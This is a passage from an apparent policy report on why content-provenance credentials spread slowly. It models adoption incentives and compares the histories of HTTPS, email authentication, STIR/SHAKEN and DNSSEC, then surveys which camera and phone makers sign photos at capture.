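Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a security technology past the first barrier to adoption. The model can represent all six, again with b set to 1 for ordinary makers.

| Strategy | A version for provenance | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | A fine for every device maker that does not sign | Signing pays with p at zero if the fine is above 2 |
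| Partial mandate | A duty to sign for makers whose devices produce over a quarter of uploads | s passes 0.25, platforms follow, and then the other makers do |
| Bundling | Tying signing to another feature that is worth 1.5 to the maker | The maker's threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Adoption within a subnetwork | Signing between an agency's photographers and its picture desk | The agency adopts, and thresholds elsewhere stay the same |
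| Coordination | Large makers and platforms agree to start on the same day | Both sides pass their thresholds together |
| Subsidy | A payment that covers 1 of the maker's cost | The maker's threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1 |

Companies have used some of these approaches for other technologies. Ozment and Schechter note that businesses first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and the wider network grew from there. Clayton (2013), in *Overview of Economic Models*, cites the internet's switch to its present communication protocol on 1 January 1983 as a successful global mandate. He also describes a scheme that is on course to fail, which would keep connections alive when a company's internet provider goes down. The company benefits only if the sites it connects to install the scheme too, and they have no reason to. In the model's terms, b is zero, and Clayton concludes that no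 first-mover advantage "means no movement occurs".

A subsidy or a fine can be temporary. A payment of slightly more than 2 would persuade every maker to sign, and platforms would then show credentials. Makers would then get 11 for a cost of 3, so the payment could stop. A payment of 1 would achieve nothing by itself, because a maker would still be 1 short with p at zero. Rohlfs's warning about half measures applies here too.

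Platforms would gain enough from adoption to pay the subsidy themselves. A platform that stood to gain 15 from universal adoption could give a maker 2 and still come out well ahead. But several platforms would share the benefit, and each would prefer that another paid. Ozment and Schechter make the same point about security technologies, where the gains are often spread too thinly among users for the winners to compensate the losers. Mandates avoid this bargaining, but they leave some adopters worse off, and those adopters will resist unless somebody covers their costs.

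Bundling avoids both problems because it gives early adopters a benefit that does not depend on others adopting. In *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira consider it as a remedy for internet standards that cost more than they are worth to their first few users. For cameras, the extra feature might be a way for photographers to prove authorship in a copyright dispute. The feature has to work before platforms do anything, or it will face the same delay as the credentials.

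Default settings are not on the list, but they may matter more for phones than anything on it. They change s and p directly without changing the thresholds. If every phone could sign but only 5 per cent of owners turned the feature on, s would be 0.05 and platforms would ignore the signatures. If phones signed by default and 90 per cent of owners left the setting alone, s would be 0.9. Similarly, a platform adds very little to p if it shows the label only in a menu.

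Pushing the platforms first has a practical advantage because device makers are waiting for enough displayed credentials, which a few large platforms could provide quickly, whereas platforms are waiting for enough signed uploads, which take years to build up. In the model, a rule or agreement covering platforms with more than a fifth of all views would be enough to get every device maker to adopt. It would work only if makers believed that the platforms would keep displaying credentials while doing so was unprofitable.

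Katz and Shapiro give a reason to doubt that large firms will volunteer. In their model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility with smaller rivals' products, even when customers would benefit, because they would lose market share. Firms with small networks tend to favour it. Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) survey of later research also discusses why dominant firms may prefer incompatibility. If any participant can block a shared standard, every participant therefore needs to gain from it, and Katz and Shapiro find that sharing the costs makes agreement more likely.

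### Why AI companies face a different problem

Device makers and platforms want the same outcome but are afraid to go first. With AI marks, a company may be better off staying out even when everyone else has joined. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that if users can move to a competitor that does not watermark, a company that does bears the added cost and loss of quality without receiving the full social benefit. The company that pays to embed the mark may not be the one that benefits from checking it.

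Suppose two AI companies sell similar image generators, and marking images costs each company 1. If only one marks its images, customers worth 3 move to the other. If both do, customers stay put and each company gains 2 from greater public trust, which leaves it 1 better off than if neither did. But a company whose rival marks its images gains 3 by not marking, and a company whose rival doesn't would lose 4 by marking alone. Each company does better by not marking whatever the other does, so neither marks, and neither would keep an agreement to mark.

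Critical mass does not help here, because universal adoption is unstable. A fine does help, but its effect depends on its size. If the fine for not marking is between 2 and 4, a company will mark if its rival does but not otherwise, so the two are again waiting for each other. If the fine is above 4, each company will mark whatever the other does.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the industry's behaviour. It argues that watermarking improves a company's reputation, while a robust scheme that outsiders can check brings costs and risks, so companies without enforceable standards tend towards minimal or symbolic marking. It proposes linked standards, audits and penalties. The reputational benefit, a high b in the model, explains why AI companies mark anything at all, but a company can get it with a weak mark that few people read.

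Susser and colleagues think an AI company's incentives to watermark depend on its customers. They expect companies that sell to other businesses to have reasons both for and against watermarking. They also think companies would resist less if watermarks were used to estimate the total amount of synthetic content rather than to accuse individual users. They are most pessimistic about watermarking when people use AI to write posts, songs or homework that others will see elsewhere. Readers and listeners would like to know whether AI was used, but the AI company has little reason to produce evidence that its tools were involved.

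*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) formally models a platform and creators who may lose by disclosing their use of AI. It compares a system in which only the platform detects and labels AI content with one in which creators must label it themselves, subject to imperfect detection and penalties. When AI output is poor, mandatory labelling mostly discourages its use without making content more valuable. When AI output is good, audiences value labelled work less, and this discount, together with the cost of enforcement, lowers the overall quality of content. By contrast, a photographer with a signing camera gains from disclosure because the record makes the picture more credible. This difference is a good reason to expect capture credentials to spread by persuasion once they pass critical mass, and AI marks to need continuing enforcement.

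### When silence starts to cost

Once many honest people disclose, the rest can be pushed to do the same, a process called unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025) cites both papers among the foundations of the present theory of disclosure. Suppose an editor buys pictures from five sources, whose pictures are genuine 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and each source can prove its own figure at no cost. If all five keep quiet, the editor assumes the average, 60, so the two best sources do better by proving their figures. The average of the remaining three is then 40, so the source at 60 discloses as well. That leaves an average of 30, and the source at 40 discloses too. Only the worst source stays silent, and the editor, who can follow the same reasoning, can infer that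 its figure is 20.

Unravelling requires disclosure to be free, verifiable and open to everyone, and the audience to draw the right conclusion from silence. Credentials fall short on all three conditions for disclosure, and laboratory tests have cast doubt on whether audiences interpret silence correctly.

Signing requires money for certificates and equipment, and it risks revealing where and when somebody took a picture. If this burden is equivalent to losing 25 points for each of the five sources, only the sources at 100 and 80 disclose. The editor then values silence at 40 instead of 20, because it covers the other three. The burden also differs between people. A witness to a massacre may have much more to lose by signing than a forger has, and risks like this keep honest people silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that an audience's uncertainty about the burden of disclosure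 can lead people to disclose unfavourable news systematically, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Neither disclosure nor silence is then a reliable guide to quality.

Verification is also partial, since a picture of a staged scene can have a valid credential. The source at 20 could therefore obtain the same record as the source at 100 for at least some of its pictures, so the editor would learn less from either the presence or the absence of a credential than the theory assumes.

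The most important failure at present is that most people cannot sign. Suppose there are many sources of each of the five kinds, and some of each kind have no signing device while the rest can sign for free. An editor who sees no credential cannot tell whether the source has something to hide or has a phone too old to sign.

| Share of sources that cannot sign | Editor's estimate for a silent source | Who discloses, if able |
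|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Sources at 40 and above |
| 10% | 34 | Sources at 40 and above |
| 50% | 51 | Sources at 60 and above |
| 90% | 59 | Sources at 60 and above |

When 90 per cent of sources cannot sign, a source that does not sign falls only about 1 point below the starting average of 60, far too little to make anyone buy a new camera. When 10 per cent cannot, it falls 26 points. Unravelling can therefore complete adoption that other forces have started, but it cannot replace a subsidy, a mandate or a default setting at the beginning.

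Stripping credentials from pictures has the same effect as sources not having signing cameras. If half of the signed pictures lost their credentials on the way to the editor, the table's third row would apply even if every source had a signing device. When the editor cannot tell how a picture arrived, platforms that remove credentials weaken the pressure on everyone to sign, including people who send pictures to editors by other routes.

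When pressure to adopt does build up, it falls on people who cannot adopt. Besides inertia, Farrell and Saloner describe a failure they call "excess momentum", in which a market moves to a new standard too readily because the people who switch ignore the harm to users stranded on the old one. Owners of older cameras are stranded in this way. When 10 per cent of sources cannot sign, their pictures are genuine 60 per cent of the time on average, but the editor puts the chance at 34 per cent and gives the most reliable photographer in the group the same rating as the rest.

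## How earlier authentication standards spread or stalled

With four older standards, senders and receivers each had reason to wait for the other to adopt first. HTTPS, which protects web pages, is now nearly universal. Email authentication spread slowly for a decade and then quickly among large senders. US law requires phone carriers to sign calls, yet in one large sample nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address directory, covers about 7 per cent of domains after 20 years.

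### Web encryption

HTTPS is the secure form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A site that uses it presents a certificate, and the browser checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate for that site's name. The visitor then knows that the page came from the named site and that nobody changed it on the way. Netscape, an early browser maker, created HTTPS in 1994, but two decades later most page loads still did not use it.

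HTTPS spread quickly once the shift to it began. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), by members of Chrome's security team, puts the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome at 30 to 45 per cent in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020.

In August 2014, Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. It described this ranking signal as very light, affecting fewer than 1 per cent of searches. Even so, site owners now had a reason to encrypt that did not depend on visitors noticing the encryption.

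Price and effort were a bigger obstacle to HTTPS. Site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. If they forgot, visitors saw an error page. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority that opened to the public in December 2015, gives certificates away and lets software on the site's server request and renew them. Hosting companies could then turn on HTTPS for all their customers at once, so many small sites became encrypted without their owners doing anything. The main browsers also bundled HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, with encryption by offering it only over encrypted connections.

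Penalties for unencrypted pages came last. In January 2017 Chrome began to show "Not secure" beside the address of unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The label didn't block access to a page. By Google's count, HTTPS already protected more than 68 per cent of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android and more than 78 per cent on Macs in February 2018, five months before the label was extended. Because the reward, the free certificates and the early labels overlapped, we can't tell from the adoption curve how much each contributed.

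Chrome's "Not secure" label did not complete the move to HTTPS either. It stayed in place after 2020, but the share of encrypted connections hardly changed. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, give several reasons for the label's limited effect. Users can overlook it, and a browser cannot show it on a page that immediately redirects to another. It also appears only after the insecure connection has exposed the user.

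Google's remedy was to make Chrome ask for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, and this shipped on schedule. The prompt had been an optional setting since 2022. Chrome 154, which turned it on by default, came out on 22 September 2026, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October Google announced that the change had reached all users.

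A Chrome prompt before every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads in 2015. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early figures from Google showing that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 per cent see three or more. Warnings are rare partly because Chrome asks again about an approved site only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks.

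Chrome also exempts private addresses, such as the one that opens a home router's settings page, from the warning. Many networks use the same private address for different devices, so no authority can certify who owns it. A warning there would penalise people for lacking a certificate they could not easily get. The exemption also changes which sites count when measuring adoption. Thompson and colleagues found that leaving out private sites raised the encrypted share from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux and from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows.

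Before the deadline, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. According to Thompson and colleagues, switching was not especially hard for many of them, but they had never looked into it. The coming penalty gave these companies a reason to review their use of HTTP. Some used it only for a link that forwarded visitors to an encrypted page, a step that users never saw.

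HTTPS is an imperfect precedent for provenance because missing encryption is itself a danger. An attacker can tamper with any unencrypted page, so a warning is accurate even if the page's owner is honest. A missing credential does not make a photo fake, so a warning helps only if the photo is likely to be fake. If 1 photo in 100 is fake, and 95 per cent of genuine photos but no fakes carry credentials, a photo without one still has an 83 per cent chance of being genuine. The coverage that let Chrome warn everyone would therefore be too low for a general warning on photos.

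With nearly every site encrypted, browser makers can also set standards for the encryption. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives site owners until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that depends on an authority using a particular type of key, as part of its preparation for quantum computers. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors to sites that haven't done so. A browser maker can give about three months' notice because a new certificate is easy to get.

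### Email sender authentication

Anyone can write any name in the "From" line of an email, and three standards are meant to stop impostors from exploiting this. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. DMARC checks that at least one of these methods confirms the domain in the "From" line, and it lets the owner tell mailbox providers whether to quarantine mail that fails, reject it, or take no action.

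DMARC resembles the remedy that Ozment and Schechter proposed for the early adopter's problem. A bank that publishes a "reject" policy announces that its genuine mail always passes authentication, so nearly 100 per cent of that mail is covered from the start.

Despite this advantage, few owners adopted it voluntarily. The table's data come from *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), which compiles earlier scans of million-domain lists.

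| Year | Domains with SPF | Domains with DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| 2015 | 42 to 47% | about 1% |
| 2018 | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| 2020 | 73.6% | no figure |

The share of domains with a policy grew tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 per cent, but 19 in 20 still had none. Less popular domains were further behind. In a sample of 247 million, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that 97 per cent had no DMARC record and more than 60 per cent had no SPF record. SPF was easier to adopt because a small organisation could write one line and leave it alone. Before a company can safely publish a strict DMARC policy, it has to find every service that sends mail in its name, including those for newsletters, invoices and payroll, or it will block its own messages.

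*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) attributes the protocols' slow uptake to a lack of critical mass. It suggests that mailbox providers mark messages from verified senders, and that policymakers or providers require authentication from sensitive domains such as banks and government agencies.

A 2017 directive ordered US civilian federal agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to the "reject" policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14 per cent to over 91 per cent within eighteen months, and later passed 99 per cent. By comparison, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), which scanned the top million domains in 2017, found DMARC on 4.6 per cent of them and on about 5.5 per cent of those set up to receive mail. The comparison is good evidence that a mandate works where one authority can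 identify everyone the mandate covers and check their compliance from outside. Both were easy here because DMARC records are public.

Mailbox providers pushed bulk senders to adopt email authentication. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required them to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. It first returned temporary errors for a small share of non-compliant mail, then began rejecting such mail. Microsoft imposed similar rules for mail to its consumer addresses in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent, though it was assessing its own rule.

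The providers could act before every sender was ready because they chose whom to penalise. A company that sends 5,000 messages a day has staff or a contractor who can add a DNS record, and it loses money when its mail bounces. A rule that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have hit clubs, schools and people running their own servers. Google's threshold limited the rule to senders who could adopt authentication quickly and fix the cause of a false alarm.

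The rules required less than the federal directive did. A DMARC policy of "none" satisfies them, and it lets a domain owner receive reports of impostors without asking anyone to block them. A fraudster can also register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and send authenticated fraud. The rules make it harder to use someone else's name, which is also about the most a capture credential could do for a news agency.

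A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer breaks it, much as resizing a photo breaks C2PA's hash. SPF fails when someone forwards a message through a server not on the sender's list. DMARC accepts either method, so ordinary forwarding rarely makes a message fail.

### Caller identification

Fraudsters can make a phone display almost any number. The US response is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing caller identification. The carrier that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number and adds a grade. An "A" means the carrier knows its customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, a "B" means it knows only the customer, and a "C" means it knows neither and is just recording where the call came in. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can use the result to block or label the call.

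Congress passed a law in 2019 that led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to require large carriers to sign calls from 30 June 2021. Smaller carriers had until 2022 or 2023. But signatures travel only over internet protocol (IP) networks. Many carriers still run older equipment, known as TDM, and calls that cross it lose their signatures.

The result is a divided market. The table below combines yearly figures from Transaction Network Services, which sells call screening (TNS 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026). The 2022 figure for the largest carriers covers all calls from them, not just calls between them. The 2024 figure for smaller carriers is an estimate based on a reported fall of nearly a quarter.

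| Year | Signed share, largest carriers | Signed share, smaller carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74% | 15% |
| 2023 | 85% | 21% |
| 2024 | 86% | about 16% |
| 2025 | 85% | 17.5% |

The mandate had most of its effect on the seven largest carriers by 2023, and it has had very little effect on the others since then. Signatures lost in transit account for much of the gap between the two groups. According to TNS, only 17 per cent of calls from the largest carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature in 2023. If the large carriers signed those calls as often as they signed calls to one another, about four in five signatures were lost on the way.

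A second company, TransNexus, counts the calls that hundreds of its carrier customers receive. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from May, cites TransNexus figures showing that the signed share fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025, more than four years after the mandate began. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025), the company suspected that carriers were routing more calls over older equipment. The share has since recovered to 44.5 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) and 54.8 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest the company has recorded. The recovery began before the FCC's new proposals, so they cannot be the whole cause.

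Some signature loss is probably deliberate. Trade groups told the FCC that fraudsters route scam calls through older equipment to remove the signatures. A carrier that does this can still claim to comply, since it signed the call before the signature was lost. Many legitimate calls also arrive unsigned, so the receiving carrier can't treat a missing signature as suspicious. Similarly, removing a credential from a photo doesn't make the photo suspicious when most photos have none.

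Signatures have also been disappointing as evidence of honesty. TransNexus classed 3.2 per cent of all calls in August 2026 as robocalls, which are automated calls that are often, though not always, illegal. Among calls with an A grade, the best available, the share was still 1.6 per cent, half the overall rate. Among calls with a C grade it was 7.8 per cent. The ten carriers whose signed calls contained the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A grade to 71 per cent of the calls they signed.

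The explanation is that carriers gain little from checking their customers. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from the volume of calls, whatever their quality. A carrier that checks its customers carefully bears the cost and may lose business, while the benefit goes to the people who receive the calls, mostly on other networks. A mandate can make such a carrier attach signatures, but it does not give the carrier a reason to ensure they are accurate. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, estimated that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it examined, so the problem is at least concentrated.

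The FCC can expel carriers from the US phone network, which gives it more power than a browser maker. Carriers may accept calls only from companies listed in its Robocall Mitigation Database, and more than 1,400 companies have lost their listing since January 2025 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). But the FCC has mostly used this power against carriers that break its rules, and a call that arrives unsigned is not by itself a breach.

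That could change under the May proposals. The FCC wants carriers to block any unsigned call that reaches them directly over an IP connection, because it considers such calls "presumptively unlawful". It proposes this only alongside rules that would bar carriers from choosing routes that drop signatures and require every intermediate carrier to sign unsigned calls arriving from older equipment. Emergency calls, calls that come straight from older networks, and unsigned calls from abroad arriving at the first US carrier would be exempt. In effect, the FCC would treat a missing signature as evidence against a call only where every honest caller should have one.

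A separate FCC proposal from April 2025 addresses the older equipment. It would give carriers two years to move to IP or adopt another way of passing on the authentication data, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. The proposal was still pending in May 2026.

Even well-designed eligibility rules can exclude legitimate callers. Relay services, which let deaf people and people with speech disabilities make phone calls through an interpreter or captions, told the FCC that they cannot obtain the credentials to sign calls because they do not count as phone companies. Some carriers have treated their calls as unsigned or threatened to, and an automatic filter cannot distinguish these callers from people evading signing.

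### DNSSEC

When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in a directory, the Domain Name System. An attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor to the wrong machine. DNSSEC prevents this by having a domain's owner sign its directory entries. The registry above the domain, such as the one that runs .com, publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key. Because the registry signs that record, a resolver can verify whether a domain should have signatures.

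DNSSEC stalled even though it fully solves the problem of missing signatures. If a signed domain's answer arrives without one, the resolver can detect that something is wrong, however few other domains use DNSSEC. Photographs have nothing comparable, since no registry lists which pictures should have a credential.

APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, publishes much of the data on DNSSEC adoption. Its *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reported that 92 per cent of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, were signed, but only 4.3 per cent of names under .com and 5.3 per cent under .net were. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* found complete DNSSEC records on 9.4 million of 227 million domains, or 4.1 per cent. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), 7 per cent of domains had a secure link to their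 registry in 2025, while resolvers checked signatures for 36 per cent of users.

The 36 per cent figure is often misleadingly given as DNSSEC's adoption rate. As the industry site CircleID points out, it largely depends on which resolver an internet provider uses, whereas the 7 per cent reflects domain owners' decisions. A signature protects someone only if both sides take part, so the two shares multiply, as signing and survival do for photographs. If they were independent, a user's lookup of a randomly chosen domain would be protected about 2.5 per cent of the time.

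Protection all the way to the user's device is rarer still. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, found that 10.4 per cent of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains, and 0.54 per cent were validated end to end.

The incentives discourage domain owners from adopting DNSSEC. Setup involves several manual steps across different companies, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, because these resolvers refuse a signed domain whose signature fails. They resolve unsigned domains normally, so an owner who does nothing loses no visitors. Much of the benefit of signing goes to visitors, and HTTPS already gives them similar protection because a site at a forged address normally cannot present a valid certificate.

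Resolver operators also have weak incentives to check signatures. APNIC (2025) found that while some internet providers were still turning on signature checks, others were turning them off, and that some were unsure why they should check. When a badly configured site stops loading, a provider that checks gets the complaints, even though the site's owner made the mistake. No browser maker warns about unsigned domains, and no large resolver refuses them.

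DNSSEC adoption is much higher where registries offer price incentives. In 2022 the share of signed domains was 59 per cent under the Czech Republic's .cz, 55 per cent under Sweden's .se, 51 per cent under the Netherlands' .nl and 48 per cent under Slovakia's .sk. The registries there offer price incentives and technical support, according to the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*. The software is the same everywhere, so technical difficulty cannot fully explain a rate of 4 per cent under .com. Even with the incentives, about half of the domains in those countries remained unsigned, and their owners still had little reason to adopt DNSSEC.

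Automation might help DNSSEC spread, as Let's Encrypt did for HTTPS. APNIC compares setting up DNSSEC today to setting up certificates before automation, and reports that several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, already update the necessary records automatically. The registry for .com, which has 42 per cent of the world's domains, cannot do the same without approval from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Engineers have since published agreed guidelines that may help it win approval. Automation would make DNSSEC easier for domain owners to set up and should raise adoption above 7 per cent. However, HTTPS also had the support of browser makers, who were willing to penalise sites that did not adopt it.

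### Where content credentials stand

The table compares the four standards with content credentials on what helped or hindered them.

| Standard | Private benefit to the first adopter | Cost of adopting | Gatekeeper able to punish absence | Survival in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | High: protects the site's own visitors at once | High until 2015, then close to nothing | Browser makers | Nearly complete |
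| Email authentication | Moderate: protects the domain's name wherever providers check | Low for small senders, higher for large ones | Large mailbox providers | Good, with some breakage |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Very low: other carriers' customers benefit | Moderate, but high for carriers with old equipment | The FCC, which can expel carriers | Poor outside IP networks |
| DNSSEC | Low: HTTPS already covers much of the risk | Moderate, with a risk of going offline | None | Good as far as the resolver |
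| Content credentials | High for some news organisations, low for most people | Moderate: certification, then a new signature for each copy | None so far | Poor |

Four histories are too few to separate the causes of adoption, especially as HTTPS had almost everything in its favour, but they do show that some advantages were not enough on their own. DNSSEC signatures reach resolvers intact and can prove that a record is absent, yet few domain owners sign. STIR/SHAKEN has a mandate and a powerful regulator, but its coverage in TransNexus's sample is still only 55 per cent because signatures get lost.

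Like HTTPS, content credentials can benefit an adopter before others join, but only in some cases. When the first sites encrypted their pages, visitors using Netscape's browser could already check the certificate, so each site gained protection without waiting for anyone else. A news agency that checks its own photographers' files benefits in a similar way, but a tourist with a signing phone does not, because most people who see the pictures have no way to check them.

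The cost of adopting credentials is unlikely to fall as suddenly as it did for web certificates. Let's Encrypt's software only has to confirm that someone controls a domain, which takes seconds. A camera or editing program has to pass a conformance and security evaluation before a certification authority will give it a C2PA certificate, and this evaluation is much harder to automate. Free software for handling credentials already exists, and a camera maker pays for the evaluation once per product instead of once per photographer. Publishers bear the recurring cost because they have to sign every resized copy.

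Large social platforms, browser makers and phone operating systems control what people see, so each could penalise content that lacks credentials, but none does. A browser can tell directly whether a site offers encryption, but a platform that receives an unsigned photo usually cannot tell whether the owner never signed it or another app removed the credential. Penalising unsigned photos would therefore sometimes punish users for something another company did.

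Content credentials are weakest at surviving transit, which is also where they most resemble STIR/SHAKEN. Most images on news sites have lost their embedded metadata, just as a call loses its signature if one network segment drops it. The FCC's proposals suggest a sensible order, which is to stop the losses, then require intermediaries to sign again where loss is unavoidable, and only then penalise what arrives unsigned. A platform that penalised unsigned photos while other platforms kept stripping credentials would be skipping the first two steps.

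A gatekeeper could still start early with a narrow group, as Google did with bulk senders. A photo need not name its source, but the account that posts it has a name. A platform could therefore let a news agency declare that every picture from its official account has a credential, and then hold back any without one. This would protect the agency if someone hijacked its account but could not sign as the agency. It would not stop fake agency photos posted from other accounts, where most forgers would post them.

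## Camera and phone makers that sign at capture

Eight well-known camera and phone makers have backed C2PA, but only Leica and Google sell devices that sign ordinary photos at no extra charge. Apple is not among the eight, and its Reference Image system is separate from C2PA. The table shows what the eight makers offer as of early December 2026 and when each product or service appeared.

| Maker | Devices that sign | How the owner gets it | Extra price |
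|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P (October 2023), SL3-S (January 2025) and others | Built into the camera | None |
| Sony | Ten Alpha and Cinema Line models | Buys a licence and installs it | $24.99 a year |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (May 2026) | Paid activation, as part of a system for newsrooms | Not in Canon's announcement |
| Nikon | Z6III (August 2025) | Requested a certificate online and switched signing on | Service suspended since September 2025 |
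| Google | Pixel 10 phones (2025) | Always on in the Pixel Camera app | None |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 phones (February 2025) | Automatic, but only for pictures made or edited with AI | None |
| Fujifilm, Panasonic | None | | |

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* (2025) calls Leica's M11-P the world's first camera with content credentials. Leica puts a dedicated signing chip in the camera, according to the photography site The Phoblographer, while most other makers add signing through firmware, the software built into the device. With a chip, every buyer can sign without registering. Firmware can reach cameras that people already own, as Sony's updates did for the Alpha 1 and Alpha 9 III.

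Sony began field trials of its signing system with news organisations in 2023. PetaPixel's *Sony Seeks Image Authenticity with a1, a1 II, and a9 III* (2025) reported that in January 2025 only selected news organisations and their staff photographers could use the system. It opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Once the owner installs a licence, the camera signs every still photo. Sony also offers Camera Verify, which checks a signed picture and publishes a report at a shareable web address. Photographers get one report credit a month free, and 30 credits cost $7.99 a month. The licence and the 30-credit plan together cost about $121 a year.

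Sony's Camera Verify makes signing useful even where social networks strip credentials, because a photographer can post a link to a verification report that anyone can read. Readers have to trust Sony's website, though, and people who see a repost without the link don't get the report.

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a credential to every photo from the Pixel Camera app. The software developer Tim Bray (2025), who examined some of these files for an IPTC conference, noted that signing is "Not optional!" and that the credential identifies the device only as "Pixel camera", which reveals less about the owner than a serial number would.

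Reports on Fujifilm's position are inconsistent. PetaPixel wrote in May 2025 that the company had followed others in supporting C2PA in 2024, but in December 2026 Stout lists Fujifilm and Panasonic as supporters that have yet to release anything.

### What signing costs a maker

A signing camera needs a private key that its owner cannot copy, because anyone who has the key can sign any file. To get a device onto C2PA's list of conforming products, its maker must document how the device creates and stores its keys and how it resists misuse. The certificate authority SSL.com explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that assurance Level 1 is fairly flexible, while Level 2 requires keys stored in secure hardware and regularly updated evidence that the device is still secure. Phones already have secure hardware for payments and screen locks, which gives phone makers a head start.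 Google's camera app has reached Level 2, and Lynch and Hanna say no mobile app outside Android currently can.

The maker also has to sign a legal agreement with C2PA. DigiCert (2026), another certificate authority, says the process is closer to certifying a product than to joining an open-source project. Once C2PA has listed the device, the maker needs a system to install certificates on cameras in the factory or over the internet.

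According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), companies in the program's first phase declare their own compliance with the requirements, because full audits would have been complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. This makes joining easier, but buyers have to rely more on the companies' own claims.

SSL.com gives away certificates for signing C2PA claims. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, it argues that each increase in rigour adds cost and asks who gets left out. Free certificates are unlikely to help a small camera maker much, because most of its costs come from engineering and documenting secure key storage.

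A maker also has to support signing for years after it sells the camera. Certificates expire, photographers need help installing them, and somebody has to run the servers that issue and revoke them. Sony's yearly licence helps fund this work, while Leica and Google have to cover it from the price of the device.

Makers also risk being blamed for wrong signatures, so they limit what they promise. Sony states that Camera Verify checks how a photo was made, but not whether it shows what someone claims. Canon warns that the recorded capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong. These warnings are accurate, and they also narrow the grounds for customer complaints or lawsuits. They would not protect a maker's reputation if its camera signed a picture it had not taken.

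### Why newsrooms are the main customers

Canon and Sony both launched signing for news organisations, and Nikon aimed its service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work must be highly trusted. A newsroom can benefit from signing without anyone else's help, because it controls both the cameras and the files and has much to lose by publishing a fake.

The cost is small for a news agency. An agency with 500 photographers and two Sony cameras each would need 1,000 licences, which would cost $24,990 a year at the price Sony charges individuals, or about as much as a few professional cameras. Before Canon launched its system, Reuters tested both cameras and found that they reliably generated authenticated provenance data.

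Individuals have less reason to pay. A freelancer might use a Camera Verify report to reassure a client, and Sony suggests posting the link on social media or in a portfolio. But hardly anyone doubts a parent's birthday photos, so the parent gains almost nothing from a $25 licence. Sony's offer to individuals is days old and is the first real test of whether photographers outside news organisations will pay to sign. Phone owners will probably sign only if signing is free and on by default, as it is on the Pixel 10.

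### The Nikon Z6III case

Nikon was the first camera maker to join both C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative, in 2021, but it did not offer signing on a camera until 27 August 2025, when firmware 2.00 for the Z6III let owners load a certificate from Nikon's cloud service and turn on content credentials. The feature was officially in beta.

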